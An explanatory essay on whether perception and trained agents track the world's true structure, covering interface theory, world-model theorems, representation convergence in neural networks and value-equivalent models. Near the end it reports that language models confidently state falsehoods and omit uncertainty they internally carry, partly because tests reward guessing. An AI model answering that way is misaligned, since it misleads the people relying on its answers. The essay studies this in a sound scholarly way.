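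Berke and colleagues describe another exception, in which an animal has more perceptual dimensions than tasks and can devote one to each task. The frog might see a color that marks pools good for laying and a brightness that marks pools good for feeding. Neither color nor brightness alone tracks salinity, so each is an interface. Together they separate fresh, brackish and salt water, which are exactly the distinctions that laying and feeding require.

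### The distinctions that tasks protect

In 2012, Hoffman and Singh considered organisms with many goals. They saw "no principled reason why" serving more payoff functions should make perception truer, but left the question open, pending detailed models. Berke and colleagues note that Hoffman's later work didn't include such models. The fitness-beats-truth theorem can't settle the question, because the two strategies it compares use the same percepts.

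Dalla Riva posted a mathematical model of the problem in March 2026, as a preprint without peer review. Each task is a function f that gives the payoff of every state of the world. An animal has one fixed way of grouping states into percepts, and for each task it estimates the payoff of what it perceives. The task distance between two states is

σ²(w₁, w₂) = average over tasks of (f(w₁) − f(w₂))²,

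where more common or more important tasks count for more. The distance is zero only if the two states have the same payoff in every task that matters. Dalla Riva proves that an animal can estimate all payoffs without error exactly when each percept covers only states at zero distance from one another. Merging two states with probabilities p₁ and p₂ adds an average squared error of

p₁p₂ σ²(w₁, w₂) / (p₁ + p₂).

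Suppose the frog's four pools are equally common, and that it lays eggs as often as it feeds. Laying is worth 10 in either brackish pool and 0 elsewhere. Feeding is worth 6 in the fresh pool and 0 elsewhere. Within each task, the two brackish pools have the same payoff, so their distance is 0 and the frog can merge them without error. The fresh and salt pools are both worth 0 for laying but differ by 6 for feeding, so their distance is (0 + 36) / 2 = 18. Merging them adds an error of 18 / 8 = 2.25. The table gives the average squared error for several groupings, and includes a version in which feeding is worth 12.

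| How the frog groups the pools | Laying only | Laying, and feeding worth 6 | Laying, and feeding worth 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pool separate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fresh; faint with strong; salt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faint with strong; fresh with salt | 0 | 2.25 | 9.00 |
| Fresh; the other three together | 16.67 | 8.33 | 8.33 |
| Fresh with faint; strong with salt | 25.00 | 14.75 | 21.50 |

The first column shows the interface result because the grouping that confuses fresh with salt water makes no errors there. Perceiving every pool separately makes none either, so selection doesn't favor it over the interface grouping, and chance mutations can merge fresh with salt water without harm. As with the creature that sees shades of gray, the interface grouping has an advantage only if percepts are scarce or use a lot of resources.

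If the frog must also feed, distinguishing fresh from salt water becomes useful, and a frog with three percepts can perceive everything it needs. A frog with only two percepts still does best with the interface grouping when feeding is worth 6. When feeding is worth 12, it does better to separate fresh water from everything else, which preserves the order of salinity but does not distinguish brackish from salt water. An additional task therefore favors accuracy only if the task is important enough or the animal has enough percepts.

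Adding tasks never reduces the number of distinctions an animal needs. In the four-state world of Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues, each task alone requires two categories, and any two tasks together require four, one for each state.

Dalla Riva also models the evolution of these groupings, assuming that fitness falls in proportion to the average error. In a very large population, selection reduces the error, and the population settles around the best grouping that mutations can reach. This may not be the best possible grouping, because the path to a better one may pass through forms that can't survive.

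In Dalla Riva's simulations, whether agents evolved to distinguish every state depended less on the number of tasks than on how strongly the tasks separated the most similar states. Agents had 11 percepts for 11 states, and populations of 500 evolved for 5,000 generations. When the tasks separated every pair of states about equally, 63 percent of agents evolved to distinguish all 11. When the tasks were narrow single-peaked functions, from the same family that Berke and colleagues used, only about 1 percent did. Within each kind of task, the number of tasks per generation made almost no difference. Some pairs of states had such similar payoffs that mutation merged them faster than selection could separate them, and the agents that merged them made very small errors.

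The theorem measures errors in estimating payoffs rather than losses from bad choices, so it can overstate how many distinctions an animal needs to make. Suppose one pool is worth 10 and another 8, and the frog only ever chooses between one of these pools and an alternative worth 5. It should choose the pool either way, so it loses nothing by seeing the two pools as the same, but the theorem counts this as an error. The difference would matter if the frog sometimes had to choose between the two pools.

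### From distinctions to resemblance

Dalla Riva's result gives us reason to expect perception to keep the distinctions that tasks require. It does not establish whether perceptions resemble the world, because the theorem treats the names of the percepts as arbitrary. An animal that saw 11 amounts of food as 11 unrelated colors would make no errors, even if nothing in the colors showed which amounts were larger. Hoffman could therefore accept the theorem and still hold that space, time and objects are icons. He could also point out that perception may still lose distinctions that no task requires.

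An animal that has to learn has a reason to preserve order as well. If 11 amounts look like 11 unrelated colors, it must learn what each one is worth for each task. If they look like a series of shades, and similar amounts usually have similar payoffs, it can infer something about the rest after learning about two or three shades. The theorem leaves out this benefit because it assumes the animal already makes the best possible estimate for every percept.

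Movement through space is probably the clearest case in which learning each response separately would fail. Worden (2024) argues in *Three-Dimensional Spatial Cognition* that fitness beats truth only when an animal has very few choices of action. For a simple choice, a shortcut may lead to the same act as an accurate model. But an animal controls its limbs at every waking moment, in positions it may never have been in before. Worden thinks no shortcut would do this as well as an accurate model of the space around the animal. His evidence that animals have such models includes informal observations, such as a tiny insect landing quickly and precisely on an uneven surface. At most, this supports Nanay's narrower claim about the properties an animal must represent to act.

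### Changing environments

An animal with a single task may also need more information than its present payoffs suggest, because the environment can change. Angelucci, Fano and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary Dynamics and Accurate Perception*, imagine sparrows that eat worms. The sparrows tend to catch the larger worms, so the worms evolve to be smaller. A sparrow whose perception evolved to track the payoffs of the larger worms will still settle for the same number and get less food. A sparrow that perceives the worms' size can move to a place where they are larger or more plentiful.

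Angelucci and colleagues support this with a model of two resources that rise and fall in slightly different rhythms. The true payoff is

U = a cos t + b cos εt − (ab / I) cos t cos εt,

where t is time, a and b are the sizes of the two fluctuations, ε sets the rhythm of the second resource relative to the first, and a smaller I means that the resources interact more strongly. The interface animal always assumes the payoff that was correct at the start. The realist animal tracks both resources but simply adds them, ignoring the interaction. Angelucci and colleagues say that the interface animal is more accurate only at the start, and that the realist is more accurate at every later time.

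This isn't quite right, because the interface animal's error starts at zero and takes time to grow. If a and b are 1, I is 4 and ε is 0.9, the interface animal is more accurate for about the first twelfth of a cycle, and again whenever both resources return to about their starting levels. But at half a cycle, its error is about 3.9 and the realist's is about 0.24.

The model also puts the interface animal at an unusual disadvantage, because that animal perceives the payoff once and never updates its perception. The comparison is therefore between an animal that keeps gathering information and one that has stopped. This comparison supports the sparrow argument only if an interface can't adjust within an animal's lifetime when the relation between worms and food changes.

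In another model, Angelucci and colleagues ask how much an animal should learn about its surroundings if it doesn't know which features will change. The environment has N features, and the animal keeps track of K of them. In each generation, f harmful changes occur, and each reduces fitness by w if the animal is ignorant of the feature concerned. Tracking K features reduces fitness by cK / (N − K), which rises steeply as K approaches N. The best number to track is

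K = N(1 − √(c / (fw))).

If c equals w, an animal facing one harmful change per generation should track no features, one facing four should track half of them, and one facing 25 should track 80 percent. The model assumes that the animal can't tell in advance which features matter. If the same few features caused harm in every generation, selection could favor tracking only those.

According to Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues, Mattes reused Berke and colleagues' code and data in 2026, in work that also bears on environmental change.

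### Measuring an animal's tasks

Whether these results apply to a real animal depends on what it uses its senses for. Berke and colleagues suggest that interface theory might describe the perception of a dung beetle, which may have only one goal for its ball of dung, but not that of humans, who may use the same branch as a weapon, a walking stick or firewood. Dalla Riva answers the charge of circularity by saying that an animal's tasks are facts about its life that researchers can measure, but the preprint doesn't measure them for any species.

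Biologists could record how often the frog uses pools for laying, feeding and hiding, and measure how salinity affects the number of surviving young for each use. Following Worden's account of selection, they could weight each task by multiplying the number of times an animal makes that choice in its life by the fitness it loses when it chooses wrongly. They could then calculate the task distance between any two salinities and predict which ones the frog should be able to tell apart.

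The biologists would have to test the prediction with a task that isn't part of the frog's normal life, such as choosing between two dishes of water when only one salinity leads to food. In its normal life, a frog might perceive a difference but ignore it because it has no reason to respond. Comparing species would be more informative. If one species uses pools only for laying and a close relative also feeds in them, the relative should be better at telling fresh from salt water. The biologists would have to check that the first species doesn't need the distinction for something else, such as keeping its own salt level within safe limits.

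The same test could show whether perception changes with goals. Biologists could train frogs to tell fresh water from salt water and test them both when hungry and when ready to lay eggs, with the same food reward each time. If perception is fixed, the frogs should do about equally well in both states. If they have a separate interface for laying, they should be unable to tell the two kinds of water apart when they are ready to lay, even though telling them apart would still earn food.

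## Whether general-purpose agents must contain a model of the world

A frog that both feeds and lays eggs has to make more distinctions than one that only lays. Researchers have gone further, offering several theorems meant to show that an agent that does well at enough different things must contain information about how its world works, whether selection, training or a designer produced the agent. They often call this information a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that they also use the term for other things, such as video generators and learned simulators. The theorems concern information that an agent, or someone inspecting it, could use to predict the results of the agent's actions.

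### The good regulator theorem

The best-known of these theorems comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) concluded that a brain that successfully regulates its owner's survival must learn by forming models of its environment.

In Conant and Ashby's setup, a regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. The regulator is successful if its outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, meaning they vary as little as possible. Suppose that in one state a regulator's responses sometimes lead to outcome A and sometimes to outcome B. Shifting toward whichever outcome is more common overall would make the outcomes less varied, so a successful regulator never mixes responses like this. If several responses lead to the same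 outcome, the simplest successful regulator uses only one of them. Conant and Ashby call this regulator a model of the system, but they prove only that its response is a fixed function of the system's state.

The theorem is much weaker than its slogan. A snail that stays sealed in its shell in all weather keeps the moisture around its body constant. Its response is the same every day, which makes it a constant function of the weather, so the snail counts as a model of the weather. Success here is measured by entropy, which reflects only how much outcomes vary, so a snail that reliably dried out would be just as successful. The proof also lets the regulator respond directly to the system's state, so it never has to infer that state. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A “Good Regulator Theorem” for Embodied Agents*, add that artificial-life researchers have built many systems that perform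 tasks with no apparent model.

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth 2021) repairs the result by making the agent store information before it knows what the information will be for. Suppose the frog sees reeds beside a pool in the morning, which makes the pool 63 percent likely to be suitable. In the evening, it learns how many young another pool would produce on average and chooses where to lay. A suitable pool produces ten young and an unsuitable one produces none. If the other pool always produces seven, the frog only has to remember to move on. But if the other pool's average could be anything from zero to ten, a frog that remembered 40 percent instead of 63 would choose wrongly whenever that average was between 4 and 6.3. The frog therefore has to remember the probability to choose correctly every evening.

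The general proof has two parts. If two observations lead to the same posterior, the same choice is best after either one in every later situation, so an agent that stores as little as possible won't distinguish them. If they lead to different posteriors, and later situations are varied enough, the best choice will differ in at least one situation, so the agent must distinguish them. The agent's memory therefore corresponds exactly to the posterior, however the agent encodes it.

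A frog with spare memory could instead remember the reeds and calculate the probability in the evening, but it would still have retained the information. The more serious limitation is that the proof assumes perfect choices and gives no error bound for a nearly optimal agent.

### Adapting to changed surroundings

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask what an agent that makes one decision must have learned if it still chooses well after its surroundings change. Their analysis covers imperfect agents.

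Two frogs might know equally well that reeds and suitable water go together. One correctly believes that suitable water makes reeds grow, and the other mistakenly believes that reeds make water suitable. They behave identically until someone plants reeds beside every pool. The first frog now puts the probability that a pool is suitable at 30 percent, the proportion of suitable pools in its range, while the second still puts it at 63 percent. If a pool elsewhere reliably produces five young, the first frog moves on and gets five, while the second lays where it is and gets three on average.

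An observer can read the first frog's estimate from its choices. Suppose that, after planting the reeds, she also makes each pool suitable with probability q and otherwise leaves the water alone. The frog knows q but not which pools she treated. If it thinks a proportion p of untreated pools are suitable, it should start laying when

q + (1 − q)p = 0.5.

If the agent switches when q reaches 2/7, then p is 0.3. The theorem's proof works the same way, finding the mixtures of changes at which the agent's best decision switches and using them to solve for the causal links and probabilities.

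These changes fix or transform the value of a variable without regard to the other variables, and the agent must choose well under every random mixture of them. Richens and Everitt also assume that the best decision depends on the state of the environment, and that the decision doesn't alter the environment. For almost all problems of this kind, the complete causal model of everything that affects the payoff can be recovered from the agent's choices if they are perfect. If the agent loses a small amount of expected payoff, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the loss, and weak causal links may be missing. Conversely, an agent with an approximately correct causal model can choose nearly as well as possible after any of these changes.

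No animal faces every possible change to its surroundings. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with fewer changes must still have some causal knowledge. This fits the frog, which doesn't need to know what makes reeds grow if nobody ever plants them.

### Pursuing many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. The environment has a finite number of states and actions, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. The agent always sees the current state. A goal is either a sequence of steps, such as reaching a state, taking an action there and seeing a particular result, or a choice between several such sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth.

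Suppose a frog on a bank jumps for a lily pad. It lands on the pad 30 percent of the time and otherwise falls in the water and climbs back. An observer who doesn't know this figure asks the frog either to turn left and then land at most k times in ten jumps, or to turn right and then land more than k times. The frog can improve its chances of meeting this goal only by choosing which way to turn.

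| k | Chance of landing at most k times | Chance of landing more than k times | Best turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | right |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | right |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | right |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | left |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | left |

The frog switches from right to left at k = 3, so the observer estimates the probability at 3/10. Ten jumps leave some uncertainty, because the frog would switch at the same point for any probability between about 26 and 36 percent. The estimate is less certain for a less capable frog. If the frog is only guaranteed to choose an option at least half as likely to succeed as the better one, it might switch at 2, 3 or 4.

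The theorem states this precisely. If the true probability is p, and the agent achieves every goal of depth up to n with at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance of success, the observer's estimate is wrong by at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

A goal with N jumps has a depth of 2N + 1, because each jump takes two steps, getting into position and then seeing the result, and the turn adds one more. The table gives the frog's largest possible error in percentage points.

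| Jumps in the goal | Agent always chooses best (δ = 0) | At least half the best chance (δ = 0.5) | At least a tenth of the best chance (δ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5 | 20.5 | 45.8 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 6.5 | 14.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 4.6 |

Even a poor agent must therefore have accurate information if it meets its minimum standard on long enough goals. But if the frog landed only 1 percent of the time, it would turn left at every k in the ten-jump goal, just as it would if it never landed. Its best turn at k = 0 would change only if the goal had at least 69 jumps. Agents that pursue only short goals can therefore ignore rare transitions, even though a rare event, such as a lion's attack, may matter a great deal to survival.

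This theorem requires less of the agent than the 2024 one. A frog could meet every goal in its own pond knowing only that reeds and suitable water go together. It would need to know whether one causes the other only if someone changed one of them. Adapting to new surroundings therefore takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in familiar ones.

Richens and colleagues also prove that their result does not extend to short-sighted agents. Suppose every goal is to reach one of some set of states with the next action. To do this perfectly, an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to succeed. If all its actions have the same effects, any choice is perfect and its behavior reveals nothing about the probabilities. Behavior on longer goals reveals more because the agent must compare a probability with other quantities, such as the chance of failing several times in a row. A single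 choice can also require such a comparison when the payoffs have different known sizes, as with the frog that learns in the evening what another pool is worth.

### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that choose at random. The extension requires δ to be below one-half, because an agent that turned left or right on the toss of a coin would always have at least half the best chance of success while revealing nothing. The bound is also looser, allowing an error of 8.1 percentage points for 100 jumps and δ = 0.2, compared with 5.1 for an agent that doesn't randomize.

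Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomize. Suppose the frog can choose between landing on its first jump, which has a 30 percent chance, and missing s times in a row. Three misses in a row have a 34 percent chance and four have a 24 percent chance, so the frog chooses missing up to s = 3 and landing from s = 4. From this switch, we can infer that the probability of landing is between about 28 and 32 percent, a narrower range than the ten-jump goal gives.

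The theorem also extends to environments that the agent can't fully observe and, strangely, still holds if the agent observes nothing. A frog in total darkness can move at random, and since there is no time limit, it will eventually make all the jumps its goal requires. Its only real decision is still the first turn, and the best turn still depends on how often it lands. Cifuentes points out that the frog could achieve such a goal without knowing that it had. If the goals concerned what the frog observes instead of what actually happens, it could achieve them perfectly without knowing how the pond works. Nobody has worked out which probabilities an observer could then recover.

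Both kinds of goal resemble something in evolution. Selection depends on what actually happens to an animal, so it could produce the right first turn in the dark. But the animal can pursue only goals it can detect. A defender of interface theory could say that the animal needs to predict only how its icons change when it acts.

### Recovering a model and representing one

The theorem of Richens and colleagues shows that an agent's choices determine the probabilities. They note that it establishes neither that the agent uses its model to plan nor what the agent knows. An observer could likewise work out the frequency of wet years from a plant lineage's mix of seeds, although no plant represents that frequency. A frog with a list of instructions, such as "if k is 2, turn right", would also reveal how often it lands, though nothing in the list would need to stand for that number.

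One reply is that an agent with limited memory could hardly store a separate instruction for every goal, while calculating from a few probabilities would take far less space. By Cifuentes's count, a world with two states and two actions already has about 10⁷⁷ goals of depth two. But the proof requires competence at only a small set of goals, about one for each value of k, and a short list of instructions covers those. The reply therefore applies only to agents that are competent at a huge range of goals, and even for them it makes an internal model likely without proving that they have one.

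In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behavior can arise from perceiving and acting without explicit representations. The theorem implies that a sufficiently competent robot of this kind would carry information about what its actions lead to, but not that it would represent that information explicitly.

In an experiment that accompanied the theorem, Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, then estimated the probabilities from the agents' choices alone. The average error was 0.171 for agents trained on 500 steps and tested on goals of depth 10, and 0.031 for agents trained on 10,000 steps and tested on goals of depth 200 or more. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. But these agents had explicitly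 learned a model of the environment and used it to choose their actions. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a model that is already there, not that an agent trained without one will develop it. Researchers have to look inside trained networks to find out whether that happens.

If an agent's choices are consistent with its own beliefs but those beliefs are false, the same method recovers the false beliefs, so it might work as a test for distorted belief. If a frog switches at the wrong k, the reason can't be that one kind of error does more harm than another, because the frog's goals have chances of success but no payoffs.

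The method's results also depend on the states and actions that the observer specifies in advance. If she describes the pond in terms of the frog's icons, she recovers the probabilities of moving from one icon to another, so the theorem can't show that the icons resemble anything beyond themselves.

Having to plan journeys limits which icons will work. Suppose the four pools lie along a river, from fresh to salt, and the frog sees fresh and salt water as the same. If it tries to move one pool downstream from the fresh pool, it reaches a brackish one, but no pool lies downstream of the salt pool. The same move from two pools that look identical therefore has different results, and the probability of each result depends on where the frog was before. An animal planning such journeys would have to tell the two kinds of water apart or remember how it got there.

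Richens and colleagues suggest that the theorem could explain how planning and related abilities evolved. If a failed attempt means death, an animal has to succeed at simple multi-step tasks without practice, which requires a world model. They argue that complex social life or uncertain food supplies are therefore not needed to explain these abilities. Their suggestion depends on how many different multi-step goals animals pursue. A frog never has to pursue a goal such as landing at most three times in ten attempts, and if its life consists of a few routines, it could manage with a rule for each.

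## Whether trained neural networks converge on the world's structure

The theorem of Richens and colleagues leaves open whether an agent represents the probabilities that its choices reveal. Researchers can look for such representations inside artificial neural networks. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units, and training adjusts the connections between them to improve a score. Researchers choose the score, so they know what pressure shaped the network, and they can record the activity of every unit. Biologists cannot choose the selection pressures on a frog's ancestors or record those ancestors' neural activity.

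### The case for convergence

A layer of a network turns each input into a list of numbers. The lists from two networks can't be compared directly, so researchers check whether both networks treat the same inputs as similar. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained in different ways on different kinds of data are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things, because the hypothesis treats photographs and sentences as different shadows of the same world.

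One test of the idea used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, it listed the ten others that a vision network treated as most similar. It also listed the ten whose captions were treated as most similar by a language model, a network trained to predict text. The score is the average share of the ten pictures that appear in both lists. Unrelated networks would score about 0.01.

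Language models that predicted text better also aligned better with vision networks, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong alignment. Among the 78 vision networks they compared with one another, those that did well on more tasks were more alike.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why neural networks' representations converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training tends to favor simple solutions.

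They also prove a result for an idealized world, in which networks learn to tell pairs of things that occur close together from pairs chosen at random. The best such network gives two things a similarity of

log [P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b))],

plus a constant. If lions and zebras each appear in 10 percent of scenes, and both appear in 4 percent, they occur together four times as often as chance predicts, so their similarity is log₂ 4 = 2. If every scene has exactly one picture and one description, a network that sees pictures and a network that reads descriptions will arrive at the same number. Real data fit this roughly in the case of color. Both the words that occur together in text and the colors that occur together in photographs yield an arrangement of colors close to the one people perceive.

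This proof concerns which observations occur together, so Hoffman could accept it and say that the networks have learned the statistics of icons. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the "events" in their idealized world may be mere labels for observations. The networks also learned from photographs and text made by people, so some of their agreement may come from human perception and interests.

### Correcting the measurements

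Some of the evidence for convergence came from flawed measures. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that several common measures give unrelated networks a positive score, and that this score rises with the number of units in a layer. Researchers also usually report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other. Comparing a 12-layer network with a 32-layer one gives 384 chances of a lucky match, so deeper networks look more alike.

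Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, and recalculating the best match many times. The score that shuffled data exceed only 5 percent of the time becomes the new zero:

corrected score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold).

Suppose a small network scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30, and a large one scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.45. Their corrected scores are 0.14 and 0.09, so the larger network's apparent advantage reverses.

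They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. For a widely used measure that compares all the similarities at once, the correlation between alignment and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but for the measure based on nearest neighbors, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are converging on which things are close to which, but not on how far apart things are.

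*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agreement extends beyond close neighbors. The researchers compared the shortest set of links that joins all 1,024 items in each network, and all 204 pairs of networks agreed on these links more than chance predicts. They then required the lengths of the links to match too. When a 10 percent difference in length reduced a match's weight by about 60 percent, agreement fell to 35 percent of its previous level. Any stricter standard would lower agreement, but larger networks' advantage in alignment also shrank. Like perceived loudness, the structure the networks share seems to preserve some relations but not magnitudes.

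Even the agreement about neighbors is coarse. The ten nearest items out of 1,024 are about the nearest 1 percent, and they may be no more alike than two pictures of cars. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched for neighbors among 15 million items, where there are much closer matches. The agreement score between a vision network and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in similarly large collections. When the researchers counted the nearest 1 percent instead of the nearest ten, the agreement between vision and language stayed about the same at every collection size.

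In an illustration by Koepke and colleagues, the vision network matches a photograph of a car with one of a car in the same pose, while the language model matches the photograph's caption with a caption that names the same model of car. Longer captions improved agreement only up to 100 to 250 words. Recent language models that do better on tests of reasoning don't align better with vision, although the earlier trend predicted that they would.

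They compare the networks to animals that live in different perceptual worlds, an idea from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll. The comparison fits Hoffman's denial that there is one true way to perceive, but not his claim that perception hides reality. Cars have both poses and models, so both networks may keep true distinctions but rank them differently.

A stronger form of the hypothesis is that researchers can translate between two networks' representations without paired examples, by matching their internal geometry. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026), which looks for such a shared geometry in brain recordings, reports that recent work has done this for artificial networks. Koepke and colleagues reply that these results come from restricted settings, such as collections with only 100 categories.

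### Orbits without gravity

All these studies compare networks with one another, so two networks that shared an error would count as aligned. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) instead compared a network with a simulated world whose laws they knew. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets orbiting suns and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each next position. The network had 109 million adjustable connections, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the positions.

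Astronomers could predict orbits from Kepler's ellipses before Newton explained them by a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. If the network had learned Newton's mechanics, it should quickly learn other tasks that depend on those mechanics. Vafa and colleagues trained it on 1 percent of the true forces in our solar system, but it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, and three of these didn't include distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

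Part of this test may be unfair. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but its mass hardly affects its orbit, so a network given only positions can learn little about the mass. This could explain errors about mass, but not formulas that leave out distance.

The same researchers trained networks to predict moves in the board game Othello. When they trained such a network further to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. In other tests, networks tended to treat two different boards alike if they allowed the same moves. This resembles an interface strategy, because the networks group boards by what matters for the next prediction. But two boards that allow the same moves now may allow different ones a turn later, so a successful network must still have access to the rest of the board. These tests show only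 which distinctions it uses most readily in a new task.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure on orbits partly to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random code, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other, and it did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues gave their networks coordinates as ordinary numbers and varied how many past positions each could use. They then scored how well they could read the force and the shape of the ellipse from the networks' internal activity, with 1 as a perfect score.

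| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse | Error in predicting the orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | larger |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | smaller |

A simple formula explains the first row. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

A network given only two positions has to work out the acceleration, which is the force per unit of mass. A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse and continue it, which also reduces the effect of small errors in the positions. This network therefore predicted better but represented the force less well. Planets do move in ellipses, so both networks learned something true, but Liu and colleagues suspect that only the force would help in unfamiliar situations.

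### The same output from different insides

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley question the assumption that better performance brings better representations. They compared networks that each produce a single image. Some came from an open-ended evolutionary search, and others were trained to reproduce the same images in the usual way, through many small adjustments that reduce the error. The two groups produced matching images but were organized differently inside, and the paper describes the trained networks' representations as fractured and entangled.

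Suppose two networks draw identical pictures of a symmetrical face. One computes the shape of an eye once and uses it on both sides, so adjusting one connection changes both eyes. The other draws each eye separately (fracture), and the connections that draw the left eye also affect the chin (entanglement). Only the first network has a part that corresponds to the face's symmetry.

This result doesn't show that evolution generally produces better representations than training, because a single image is a very small task and the evolutionary search had no fixed target. It also doesn't directly contradict the evidence of alignment, because two networks can represent the same things as similar even if one computes the similarities in a far more tangled way.

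*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the gap as one between observing and intervening, because two representations can fit every observation equally well and still give different predictions about what would happen if someone changed something. The two frogs differ in the same way, although both know equally well that reeds and suitable water go together.

### Models that predict only value

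Some networks learn a model of their surroundings and use it to plan. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, the agent needs to know how good each state is. It estimates this with the Bellman update:

value of a state = expected reward now + γ × average value of the next state,

where γ is a discount on future rewards. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calls two models value equivalent if they give the same updates for a chosen set of policies (rules for acting) and value functions (assignments of value to states).

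Suppose a jumping frog has a 30 percent chance of landing on the left lily pad, a 30 percent chance of landing on the right one, and a 40 percent chance of falling in the water. Either pad is worth 10 and the water is worth 0. A false model gives the frog a 60 percent chance of landing on the left pad and no chance of landing on the right one. This model and the true one both predict an average value of 6, so they are equally useful. If a fly then settles on the right pad, making that pad worth 10 and the left one worth 0, the true model predicts 3 and the false one predicts 0. Only the true probabilities give the right answer in both situations.

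A value-equivalent model is therefore a close counterpart of an interface strategy, and can even be wrong about what follows from an action. According to *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), such models can ignore aspects of the environment that don't matter for the task and, when capacity is limited, can outperform traditionally trained models of the same capacity. Grimm argues that value equivalence explains the success of several systems, including MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go without receiving the rules.

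In 2023, Jinke He and colleagues found that MuZero's learned model could not reliably evaluate policies unlike those in its training, which limited how much MuZero could improve by planning. We would expect this of a model that fits only a limited set of policies and values. It is also evidence that fitting only a limited set has a drawback, because planning is most useful when it finds a better policy than the current one.

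### What a network represents and what it says

Huh and colleagues suggested that larger language models should make fewer false statements if networks are converging on an accurate model of reality. But a network may represent something accurately and still produce a false sentence, just as an antelope may flee without believing there is a lion.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give two reasons why language models confidently state falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. During the initial training on text, a model will make errors wherever it can't distinguish true statements from false ones. These errors persist because most tests reward guessing. A correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than answering "I don't know".

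Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions with certainty and has a 25 percent chance of getting each of the rest right. The table gives its expected score under three ways of marking.

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Guesses on the other 40 | Answers "I don't know" on the other 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 1/3 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 40 | 60 |

If a wrong answer loses c points, guessing raises the expected score only when the probability of being right is above c / (1 + c). That threshold is 50 percent for a penalty of 1 point and 90 percent for a penalty of 9 points. Kalai and colleagues therefore recommend changing how existing tests are scored. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, and adds that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones.

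The arithmetic shows why guessing is rewarded, but not how much of models' guessing results from that reward. There is more direct evidence that language models rarely signal their guesses. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models expressed doubt in 25 percent of their wrong answers and 11 percent of their right ones. Answers that expressed doubt were wrong 64 percent of the time and the others 40 percent, so doubt was a real but weak sign of error.

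None of these figures shows what the models represent. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large language models could estimate fairly well how likely their own answers were to be right, if the questions were suitably formatted. A model can therefore carry information about its uncertainty that its ordinary answers leave out. Researchers could test whether scoring causes this omission by training copies of one model under different penalties for wrong answers. If scoring changes only the models' answers, the number of guesses should change while confidence estimates read from their internal activity stay equally accurate.

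### Pressures and tests

The case for accurate representation is strongest when a network must use the same information for many purposes. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) argues that networks can converge on the structure of the world, even with limited energy or computing power, if their tasks together cover all the dimensions of the underlying data. Huh and colleagues concede that for a narrow purpose there may be "effective representations detached from reality". Scoring a network on predicting the next item can also reward a shortcut when the network can use a long record, as the ellipses show. Limiting the record can favor learning the underlying law, even though it makes the predictions worse.

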